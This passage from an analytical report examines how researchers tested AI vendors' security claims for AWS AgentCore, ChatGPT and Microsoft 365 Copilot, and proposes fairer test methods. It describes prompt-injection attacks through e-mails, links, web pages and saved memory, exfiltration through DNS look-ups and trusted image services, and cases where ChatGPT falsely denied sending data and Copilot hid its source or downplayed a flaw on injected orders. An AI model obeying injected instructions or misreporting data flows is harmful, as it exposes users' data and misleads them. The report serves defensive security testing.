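AWS responded that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode gives network access only to Amazon S3, its storage service, and that look-ups are on because S3 operations need them. It recommended VPC mode for complete isolation and thanked the researcher, Kinnaird McQuade, for prompting it to clarify the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reports that AWS considered the behaviour intended.

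This defence has some merit. A program has to look up S3's address before it can fetch a file from S3, and BeyondTrust acknowledges that customers had wanted S3 access from the sandbox. But a program can find Amazon's servers without looking up third parties' domain names.

Unit 42 tested these separately. Its researchers had noticed that the sandbox apparently needed to send logs to S3, and suspected that this required an outside connection. As a control, they first looked up the name of an Amazon service, which they expected to work. They then looked up google.com, and that worked too. Unit 42 reported the leak on 17 November 2025, the same day that AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback.

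AWS's earlier actions also fit poorly with the claim that it had intended the behaviour all along. It had deployed a fix, and it gave the leak a high severity score even after deciding to leave it open. Perhaps the fix broke something customers relied on, and AWS decided that this mattered more than closing the leak. That would be a defensible engineering decision, but the original claim of network isolation would still be untrue.

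The revised documentation described "limited external network access" and explicitly mentioned look-ups. This corrected the claim but did not make any customer safer. Unit 42 points out that customers who trust the isolation often give a sandbox powerful permissions they would never give an interpreter with internet access. Changing the wording did not remove those permissions, and a company that had chosen sandbox mode in October because of the old sentence had no particular reason to reread the page in January.

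Unit 42 also found a weakness in how agents obtain their temporary credentials, and AWS did change the product in response. From 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents used a safer method by default.

### The April fix and the routes that remained

AWS closed the look-up channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust's publication. The timing suggests that publicity helped prompt the fix, although AWS may have had other reasons to return to it.

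Mariusz Gebala, a cloud security practitioner, tested all three network modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, the code could look up the names of AWS services but no outside names, and it could open connections only to S3. The same script looked up outside names in public mode, so a faulty test doesn't explain the difference. Since sandbox code could still reach S3, S3 access had never needed unrestricted look-ups.

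Gebala suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing public mode under an older label, but this is unlikely because BeyondTrust had found the same leak in sandbox mode and AWS had reproduced it. A test in late April can't show how the sandbox behaved the previous November.

AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers because it "provides complete network isolation". Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, yet code running in it could still look up google.com. After Gebala added AWS's filter for DNS look-ups, look-ups of outside names failed, while those of Amazon's names still worked. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could use this filter to prevent the leak, so it hadn't hidden the need for one, but the isolation was complete only for customers who added it.

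The evidence for this leak is weaker than the evidence for the original one. Gebala didn't set up an outside server to receive a signal, and Amazon could have answered a query for such a popular name from a stored copy. The channel was probably open, but the test didn't prove it. Using an outside server would have been cheap, since the whole experiment took about six hours and cost $0.08.

Sandbox mode also still allows access to S3, as documented. Attackers can rent S3 storage too, and the sandbox may be able to reach it. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes a demonstration in which a researcher used this route to control a sandboxed interpreter remotely, after AWS had closed the look-up channel. Blocking S3 would remove a feature that customers want, so customers have to limit what the interpreter is permitted to read and write.

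A later version of AWS's documentation, *Resource management*, describes sandbox mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services" and no longer mentions look-ups. The description is accurate, but a customer might assume that the mode allows access only to their own storage.

### ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that serve a similar purpose to AgentCore's virtual machines. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. OpenAI had also built an official way to send data out. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured with their own instructions and files, can pass information to an outside service, but ChatGPT first shows the user where the data will go and asks for approval.

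Check Point Research tried to reach the internet from ChatGPT's container in the ordinary way, but the environment blocked the attempt. DNS lookups still worked, as they had in AgentCore, and provided a channel to the researchers' server.

For the demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT responded with a medical assessment while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment. The user saw no warning or request for approval.

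The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not, and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point, ChatGPT had given no warning because the model assumed the container couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the look-ups as a transfer. The same assumption would explain the denial without any intent to deceive, though researchers outside OpenAI can't confirm what caused the answer. If the model's answer depends on the same belief about the sandbox as the vendor's claim, the answer will be wrong whenever the claim is wrong.

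A user could also trigger the attack without a custom GPT by pasting in a single malicious prompt, and people often copy prompts from websites that promise better results. After that, each new message could leak. The custom GPT was more troubling because the user only had to open it and start talking. OpenAI doesn't give GPT builders access to users' conversations, but the leak let a malicious builder get around that restriction.

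As in AgentCore, the channel worked in both directions. The researchers could run commands in the container from outside, and neither the commands nor their results appeared in the chat. The commands also bypassed the safety checks that normally apply to the model's actions.

OpenAI confirmed the flaw but said it had already found it internally. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. Outsiders can't check when OpenAI discovered the flaw, but if its account is right, the channel stayed open for some time afterwards, since Check Point could still use it.

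Check Point, BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise such findings. Check Point's head of research told The Hacker News (2026) that people shouldn't assume AI tools are secure by default. But the central findings don't depend on trusting these companies, because AWS reproduced the AgentCore leak and OpenAI confirmed the underlying problem in ChatGPT.

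### A service shared between accounts

Programs often need additional software packages, which they can't download directly from inside a sandbox closed off from the internet. Willison found that ChatGPT's containers couldn't make outbound requests but could install packages through an internal OpenAI service that acted as an intermediary. Containers belonging to different accounts all used this service.

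In September 2026 Check Point reported that containers could also leave information on this service for one another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers wrote a value from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. This showed that the accounts weren't fully separate.

The researchers then showed that an attacker could use this channel to take a victim's e-mail data. They left instructions on the shared service and had the victim's ChatGPT session pick them up. During one ordinary reply, the session fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. The attack required the victim to first use a prompt or shared conversation prepared by the attacker. The potential damage depended on which other services the victim had connected, such as Google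 Drive or Microsoft Teams.

The victim saw a normal answer. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only clue was a label beside it, which ChatGPT recorded after the data had been read. OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the internal service out of use.

The test that exposed the earlier leaks, watching an outside server, would have missed this one because the container sent the data only to a service inside OpenAI's systems. The attacker then collected it as an ordinary ChatGPT user. To find this kind of leak, a tester also has to watch a second account.

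ChatGPT had a similar flaw in 2024. Each user had a separate container, but all the GPTs that one person used shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* explains that one GPT could therefore read or overwrite files the same user had given to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. The 2026 flaw was more serious because it crossed from one person's account to another's.

The weakness may also have had consequences beyond a demonstration. Check Point says it found the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to medianet, Check Point believes both cases originated in the same shared service.

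OpenAI has since fixed another restriction, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, after researchers found that attackers could use crafted content to bypass it and steal chat data (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

### The literal sentence and the natural reading

The tests refuted different things, depending on how carefully the vendor had worded its claim.

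| Product and claim | Result | Literal sentence | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore sandbox mode: "complete isolation with no external access" | Data left through name look-ups | False | False |
| AgentCore VPC mode: "complete network isolation" | Outside look-ups worked unless the customer added a filter | Probably false without the filter | Probably false without the filter |
| AgentCore sandbox mode, later wording: limited access to AWS services | Storage access could still serve as an outbound channel | True | Too reassuring for a reader who expects access only to their own storage |
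| ChatGPT: no direct outbound requests | Data left through name look-ups | Arguably true | False |
| ChatGPT: separate containers for different accounts | Data moved between accounts through a shared service | Arguably true | False |

The original AgentCore claim was false on any reasonable reading. "Complete" and "no" allow no exceptions, so AWS could defend the product only by replacing the sentence. Strictly speaking, it was wrong even without the leak, since the sandbox could reach S3. Few customers would have objected to that access, which they wanted and could control through permissions, but the look-ups could carry data to a stranger.

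OpenAI's claim is harder to judge because of the word "direct". ChatGPT's container sent a look-up service a request for an address, and other servers passed the request to Check Point's server. OpenAI could reasonably say that this request was indirect and that its claim had been true all along. Check Point also tried to make an ordinary connection, which was blocked, and this supports the literal claim.

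But someone deciding whether to upload a medical file wants to know whether a stranger can get it, however many servers it passes through. If OpenAI's claim is read as an assurance that strangers can't get the data, the findings that Check Point published in March and September both refute it. ChatGPT's own statement is easier to assess than OpenAI's because it didn't include the word "direct". ChatGPT told the user that the data hadn't gone anywhere, which was false.

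A tester can avoid much of this argument by writing down both readings beforehand. For ChatGPT, the narrow hypothesis is that code in the container can't open a connection to an outside server. The broad one is that nothing from the session reaches any other person without the user's approval. Check Point's test disproved the broad hypothesis but not the narrow one. A report that gives both results makes it harder for the vendor to respond by rebutting a claim the tester didn't make.

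## Claims that injected instructions are blocked: Microsoft Copilot

Network isolation helps only after an injection has worked, by keeping the attacker's code from sending anything out. Microsoft also claims to stop the injection itself, using classifiers, which are separate programs that judge whether a piece of text is an attack. On one security page, Microsoft writes both that these classifiers "detect and reduce instances" of indirect prompt injection and that they "detect and block prompt injection at multiple layers".

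The second wording is a stronger claim than the first. Many customers would read "block" as "block every time", and one successful injection refutes that claim. Microsoft could reply that it meant "usually", as in "a spam filter blocks spam", but the claim would then need a success rate, and Microsoft's page doesn't give one.

The statement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise assistant that works with a company's mail and files. Copilot Personal is a separate consumer product. Researchers have extracted data from both, but a flaw in Copilot Personal can't refute a claim about Microsoft 365 Copilot.

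### The layers and what each should stop

Microsoft doesn't rely on classifiers alone. Its page and the published attacks together reveal at least six layers in the enterprise product:

| Layer | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on incoming text | An injected instruction reaching the model |
| Filter on links in the answer | The user clicking a link that carries data to an outsider |
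| List of sites the browser may load images from | An image request carrying data to an attacker's server |
| Human approval | Copilot sending an e-mail or taking another sensitive action by itself |
| The user's permissions | Copilot reading data that is closed to the user |
| Code sandbox | A program written by the model running without restrictions |

Microsoft says on its page that it removes "unnecessary" ways for data to leave, but doesn't list them. Outside researchers encountered two such measures, the link filter and the list of approved sites. Microsoft also relies on sensitivity labels, which customers apply themselves and which failed in a separate case covered in the next section.

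Several imperfect layers can give good protection if they fail independently. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But this calculation treats attacks as random draws. An attacker who finds a way past the first layer can reuse it while working on the second, so the effort needed is closer to the sum of the effort for each layer than to the thousand attempts the calculation implies.

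### EchoLeak

The researchers who found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), worked in just this way. They belonged to Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, which Cato Networks later bought. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives the flaw's CVSS score as 9.3 out of 10.

An attacker outside the company only had to send an employee an e-mail. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the e-mail to help answer it. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering several common office topics in one long message (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

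The classifiers missed the e-mail because its instructions seemed meant for the human recipient and it never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such text inherently hard to detect and adds that good training examples of real injections are scarce. Colleagues often ask each other to gather project information, so a classifier strict enough to block every such request would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

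The researchers still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link, so they had a working attack that required one click. They then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the browser blocked the request because their server was not on the list of approved sites.

Next they searched the list for a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses. A SharePoint function did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams function did it without requiring an invitation. The victim's browser requested the image through Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams forwarded the request, including the data in it, to the attacker.

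A tester who had stopped at the blocked image would have reported that the defences worked. Microsoft says it requires approval for actions that could "alter or egress content". The image that did load sent content out without triggering the approval layer, presumably because Copilot treated it as part of displaying an answer.

Copilot normally names its sources, but the e-mail included a request that the reader not refer to it, and Copilot followed it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study published in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image. They conclude that the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites "each failed under modest adversarial pressure". They worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so "modest" is their interpretation of Aim's description.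 The flaw is well established, because Microsoft acknowledged and fixed it.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and deployed it on its servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack before the fix. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research both came out on 11 June.

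Reddy and Gujral also estimated, without running experiments, which defences would have helped. They expect that marking outside text as untrusted would not by itself have prevented the zero-click theft, but that a stricter list of sites would have. They also suggest never using mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This would defeat EchoLeak by design, but it would make Copilot less useful for projects that involve suppliers or clients.

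### A leak within the user's permissions

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the documents and messages Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the company. The user could already access all of this, so Microsoft's statement about permissions was still true even though the data could reach an outsider.

Reddy and Gujral describe the result as "full privilege escalation". Permissions failed in the sense that an outsider gained the use of an employee's access, but Copilot's own access never grew. An access list checks which user Copilot is acting for, and Copilot was acting for the employee, although the outsider's text determined what it did with the data it retrieved.

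Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a narrower name than "prompt injection" will help engineers design defences. He compares it to stack overflows, a kind of memory error in conventional programs that programmers could build a specific protection against once they had singled it out. It is still unclear whether language models allow an equally specific protection.

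### Four later findings

Researchers published four more attacks on Copilot in 2026. Two affected the consumer product, and the other two affected the enterprise product.

| Finding | Product | What the victim had to do | Claim or safeguard affected | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Check on data in outgoing web requests | Reported August 2025, fixed January 2026 |
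| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Removal of outbound channels | Fixed by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click a link, or ask for a summary of a web page | Prompts run only when the user submits them; web pages cannot change stored memory | Reported December 2025, fixed August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Blocking of injections; removal of outbound channels; isolation of the code sandbox | Reported July and August 2026, fixed September to November 2026 |

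### Reprompt and SearchLeak

The security company Varonis found the Reprompt attack on Copilot Personal. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site, and Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it. The attack falls between direct and indirect injection, since the attacker wrote the prompt but the victim's click delivered it.

Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from an outgoing web request. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a test with an invented secret phrase, a simple form of canary data. Copilot removed the phrase from its first request but sent it in the second, because the safeguard covered only the first. A test with only one request would have missed the leak.

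After the first prompt, the attacker's server sent further instructions based on what it had already received, so no one could tell from the original link what the attacker had taken. The theft could continue after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

The Next Web reports that Varonis notified Microsoft of Reprompt in August 2025 and that the patch arrived in January 2026. Varonis' page carries a date in June 2026 and says that Microsoft had patched the flaw "as of today's date", but the June date comes from an update about SearchLeak and is not the date of the Reprompt patch. Varonis says that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

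SearchLeak brought the same kind of link to the enterprise product. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, writes that Varonis was surprised to see it work there, given the extra safeguards that enterprise products are supposed to have. The target was Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds material in a company's mail, calendar and files. The attack needed three weaknesses together:

- Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions.
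- Copilot neutralised dangerous content only after it had finished its answer, while the browser was already displaying the unfinished one and loading its images.
- The list of approved sites included Bing, and a Bing feature would fetch an image from any address.

The second weakness is timing. The data had left a moment before the answer was finished, so a tester who looked only at that answer would have thought the filter worked.

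As with EchoLeak, the attacker could reach only what the victim could, including one-time security codes sent by e-mail. Until they expired, those codes could be used to enter the victim's other accounts. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its servers and assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Varonis published its account on 15 June.

Reports of SearchLeak's severity vary widely. Microsoft rated it "critical" on its own verbal scale but gave it a medium CVSS score of 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no action from the user. The Next Web disputes this, saying the database's entry also shows 6.5. TechRadar reported "10/10 critical", perhaps by turning Microsoft's verbal rating into a number.

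The difference between the 6.5 and 7.5 scores is whether the victim has to click. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, a flaw that is easy to exploit over the internet without an account, and that exposes data without altering it, scores 7.5 if the victim does nothing and 6.5 if the victim has to act. SearchLeak required a click, so 6.5 is the better-supported score. It may still understate the danger to a company with thousands of employees, since only one of them has to click.

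### CoSnitch

Varonis researchers found the company's third Copilot flaw of the year by asking Copilot Personal how a prompt could run without the user submitting it. Copilot answered that this was impossible and explained why. The researchers followed up on each explanation. One answer mentioned an undocumented feature that Copilot described as disabled, but it worked when they tried it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) calls this method "meta-hacking" and presents Copilot as having informed on itself. A more cautious description is that Copilot's answers gave the researchers something to test, and the experiment provided the evidence. Copilot's answer was right that the feature existed but wrong that it no longer worked, so anyone who accepted the whole answer would have concluded that the product was safe.

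With this feature, one click on a link ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session. The prompt could search the victim's connected services, such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. Copilot then sent the results out using its ordinary ability to fetch web pages. In one test, it retrieved an e-mail containing a readable password.

Varonis writes about data theft from enterprises, which is possible if employees connect work accounts to the consumer assistant. But it tested Copilot Personal, so CoSnitch isn't direct evidence for or against Microsoft's statement about its enterprise classifiers.

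Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and shipped patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft applied the fix on its servers. The flaw is CVE-2026-24301, and Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives its score as 8.8.

### Instructions saved in memory

Another Varonis finding, CoSnitch, required a different action from the user, who had to ask Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's text to its memory, which it uses in later conversations. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the same effect in a mock application in 2023, and Varonis showed it in a commercial product.

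The saved text stayed active until the user found it in the memory settings and deleted it. Changing a password or signing out everywhere had no effect, because the attacker no longer needed access to the account. In one demonstration, the researchers used a saved instruction to make Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. No data left the product in that case, so a test that checked only for outgoing data would have missed the attack.

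To test whether an injected instruction persists, the tester shows the assistant a page with a harmless instruction, such as to always mention an invented project name, then starts a new conversation on an unrelated subject. If the name appears, the instruction has persisted. A second account that has never seen the page serves as the control. The tester also checks the list of saved memories, because an instruction may be stored there without affecting that answer.

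Persistence also makes the flaw harder to fix, because blocking web pages from writing to memory doesn't remove what earlier pages wrote. A vendor would also have to find and delete those entries, or tell users to check their own. Varonis says that the change to memory leaves no record that customers' security software would flag, though Microsoft may have records of its own.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, from the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs. Each again started with an unread e-mail that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three.

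The attacks sent data out through different channels. In the first, the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing passed the data on to an outside server. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this channel with SearchLeak's, which had needed a click.

The second attack used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and this processing sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A tester who watched the outside server for only thirty seconds would have missed the transfer.

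The third attack broke the isolation of Copilot's code interpreter and sent data directly to an outside server. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that such sandboxes had no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Like AWS's original claim about AgentCore, this guarantee was absolute, so one successful transmission refuted it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov found no confirmed public scores for the other two flaws.

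Cato's researchers also used AI agents to find these weaknesses. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. They worked much like the adaptive program that broke through Jannawar's hardened systems, and using them takes much less work than having a person write each variation.

Copilot stayed within the user's permissions in all three attacks. Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

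### Why the fixes don't establish the general claim

Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published with EchoLeak in 2025. Microsoft closed the Teams route that EchoLeak had used, but a year later SearchLeak went through Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, and Cato reported another route through Bing within about two and a half months. The two Bing routes may have used different functions, but both depended on a trusted Microsoft service passing data to an untrusted address.

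Each fix supports the narrow claim that a particular attack no longer works. The general claim that Copilot blocks injected instructions also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. EchoLeak and ReLeak each refuted the general claim, if "block" is read strictly, for Copilot as it was then. SearchLeak is weaker evidence against it because the instructions arrived as the user's own search, which the classifiers may not have been meant to check.

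New features also keep adding routes. Copilot's ability to create files and run code opened two of the three routes in ReLeak. Knight (2026) reports in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that another company, Rubrik, demonstrated a different escape from Copilot's sandbox in August 2026, which began with a single Word document. A test from early 2025 could not have covered features that Microsoft added later.

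Some accounts make the pattern look worse than it was. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak disclosures were a year apart. Reprompt, disclosed between them, affected the consumer product, so it couldn't have bypassed EchoLeak's fix unless the two products shared the repaired component. Yet after SearchLeak, The Next Web wrote of three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish.

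Microsoft changed the product after every one of these reports, which also compares well with AWS's decision to change its documentation. Because Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, they reached all customers without anyone installing an update. The fastest ReLeak fix took roughly four to seven weeks, and the CoSnitch fix took about eight months. However, outsiders can't examine server-side repairs. They can only repeat the old attack, and if it fails, they can't tell which layer stopped it.

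None of the published accounts reports a real attacker using these flaws. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak, and Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. The strength of this evidence depends on who looked, and Microsoft was at least well placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

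For CoSnitch, the statement comes from Varonis, which can't see Microsoft's logs. For ReLeak, the summary above Faisal's article attributes the assurance to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato, and so does Antipov. Saying that Cato knows of no victims is a much weaker claim than saying that Microsoft searched and found none.

Varonis and Cato sell security products, as do the companies behind the sandbox findings, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own defence. But Microsoft fixed the flaws, which confirms that they were real.

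The commercial interest has more effect on which results go unpublished. A security company gains little from announcing that it attacked Copilot for a month and failed, so the public record consists almost entirely of successful attacks. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That may be right, but five successful attacks can't establish it without the number of attempts. If the EchoLeak team needed a week to find a flaw in 2025 and three months in 2026, Copilot would have become considerably harder to attack, but the published list of flaws would look the same.

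## Claims about customer-set controls: Copilot sensitivity labels and Atlassian Rovo's web search switch

Many safeguards are settings that a customer's administrator controls, such as keeping confidential mail out of an assistant's answers or stopping the assistant from using the web. The vendor states what the product will not do once the administrator has chosen the setting. By contrast, customers usually can't switch off Microsoft's injection classifiers, so they can't compare Copilot with and without them.

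These claims are easier to test because the tester can make the same request with and without the restriction. If Copilot summarises an invented confidential e-mail when the restriction is off but refuses when it is on, the restriction works for that request.

Even a clear difference between the runs shows only that the control works where the tester looked. Microsoft's control over labelled mail worked in the inbox but failed in two other folders. With web search switched off, Atlassian's Rovo could still send data to the web.

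### What a sensitivity label does

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on a file or an e-mail. The label alone doesn't stop Copilot from using the item. Microsoft gives customers several ways to make a label do this, and they differ in what they cover.

| Control | Effect on Copilot, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules for handling sensitive content | Copilot doesn't use the content of items with the chosen labels, but may still list them as sources |
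| Encryption without the right to copy text | Copilot doesn't summarise the item for a user who lacks that right, but may link to it |
| Label setting for Office apps | Copilot can't analyse the item inside certain Office apps, but may use it elsewhere |

Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a company that excludes items labelled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential" from Copilot's summaries. The company wants to reduce the risk that personal data covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, appears in the summaries. Microsoft writes that the content of a blocked item "isn't used in the response or accessed by Copilot".

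According to Microsoft, the person who encrypts an item always keeps the right to copy from it, so Copilot can return the content to that person. A tester who encrypts a document and then asks Copilot about it from the same account might report a failure when the product is working as documented.

The DLP rule for e-mail was fairly new when it failed. Microsoft had scheduled a public preview for June 2025 and general release for August.

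### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled e-mails that their DLP policies should have blocked. Microsoft acknowledged the problem 13 days later in service advisory CW1226324. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. The fault didn't appear to affect other folders.

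Here, an employee only had to ask an ordinary question about their own mail. No attacker was involved, unlike with Copilot's injection flaws, which required someone to plant instructions.

Suppose Ana sends Ben a labelled message about an invented project, leaving one copy in her Sent Items and another in his inbox. While the fault was active, Copilot could have summarised the message for Ana but refused to do so for Ben, even though the label and the policy were the same. An obvious test is to send a message to a second account and ask Copilot about it there, and Copilot would have passed. If the tester had repeated this and seen 1,000 refusals, they could have put the leak rate for Ben's inbox below 0.3%, but they would have learned nothing about Ana's Sent Items.

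Some incoming mail may have been exposed too. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the two folders presumably contained whole threads, including messages the user had received.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot Chat by sending a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. This refusal is more informative than "I found nothing" because it shows that the search worked. Microsoft's fix had already reached the account, so the test supports the claim that the fix works but can't confirm the original fault. The customers' reports and Microsoft's admission are enough to establish that fault.

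It is also unclear what "accessed" means in the reply. Microsoft's system had connected the invented name with the blocked message. If the name appeared only in the message's body, the search index must have contained text from that body. Microsoft could answer that searching an index doesn't count as Copilot accessing the content.

Microsoft was rolling out the fix by 10 February. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that the bug may have affected confidential e-mails from before 20 February. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices didn't include when the bug was introduced or how many customers and e-mails it affected.

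Office 365 for IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or had come with a later change. If it had always existed, testers would have caught it by checking Sent Items once at launch. If an update introduced it, they would have had to repeat the check after that update.

### The claim that Microsoft's reply answers

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who told the news site BleepingComputer that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, since the messages were in the users' own folders. The spokesperson was defending Microsoft's permission statement, that Copilot surfaces only data the user may view, and the incident does not contradict it.

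But the customers were complaining about their DLP policies, which exclude from Copilot items that the user is already authorised to see. Microsoft's reply would have been true even if the policies had never blocked a message.

Companies have good reasons to keep Copilot away from material that their employees are allowed to read. An employee can paste a summary into a document with weaker protection than the original. Injected instructions in Copilot's context can also reach any material there. A company may have promised a client not to process certain records with AI.

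The harm was probably small. Office 365 for IT Pros accepts that exposing drafts matters less, because they are personal to the user and nobody else has received them, but it still counts the exposure as a violation of the policy. That seems right, because the claim about labelled mail was false for two folders, although the incident was much less dangerous than EchoLeak, which could send data to an outsider.

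### Exceptions and the scope of a fair test

Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft's documentation, where the company wrote that labelled content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps "remains available" to it elsewhere, for example in Teams and Copilot Chat. This seems to excuse the fault, since a reader could easily conclude that customers had complained about documented behaviour.

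However, the passage describes the label setting for Office apps, and the January reports concerned DLP policies. Microsoft's documentation for DLP policies explicitly includes Copilot Chat, so the Teams exception doesn't apply to them. A customer had asked about the exception in June 2024, linking to the documentation for the label setting, and a Microsoft employee replied that only Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook were listed as supported.

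Two testers could therefore watch Copilot Chat summarise the same labelled document and correctly reach opposite verdicts. Copilot behaved as documented if the administrator had used only the label setting, but the control failed if a DLP policy covered the document. A test record that says only "labels were on" doesn't support either verdict.

DLP policies have exceptions of their own, which determine what a fair test can count as a failure:

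| What the tester sees with a DLP policy in place | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Copilot lists a labelled file as a source but doesn't use its content | Documented behaviour |
| Copilot summarises a labelled e-mail sent in December 2024 | Outside the claim, which covers e-mails sent from 1 January 2025 |
| Copilot uses a labelled calendar invitation | Outside the claim |
| Copilot summarises a labelled file one hour after the administrator created the policy | Inconclusive, because changes can take up to four hours |
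| Channel Agent, an assistant in Teams, summarises a labelled file | Outside the claim, because Microsoft says the policy can't prevent this |
| Copilot Chat summarises a labelled e-mail sent in 2026 from Sent Items | Failure |

Customers may still want to test behaviour that the claim doesn't cover. Channel Agent, for example, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it can summarise a file for people who aren't allowed to open it. Microsoft documents this, warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. Demonstrating the problem could persuade a company to turn off Channel Agent, but it wouldn't show that Microsoft's claim about DLP is false.

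A pass in one app is also weak evidence that the control works in another. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each app has to check for itself whether a policy applies, so Word could do this correctly while Excel does not. Testing twenty combinations of app and storage location once each will usually reveal more than testing one combination twenty times.

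Microsoft keeps changing the scope of these controls. Its DLP documentation lists only files stored in its SharePoint and OneDrive services, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes extending the block in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to files on the user's device and in other locations. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the separate label setting would cover all, rather than some, of the connected services that analyse content in those three apps, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

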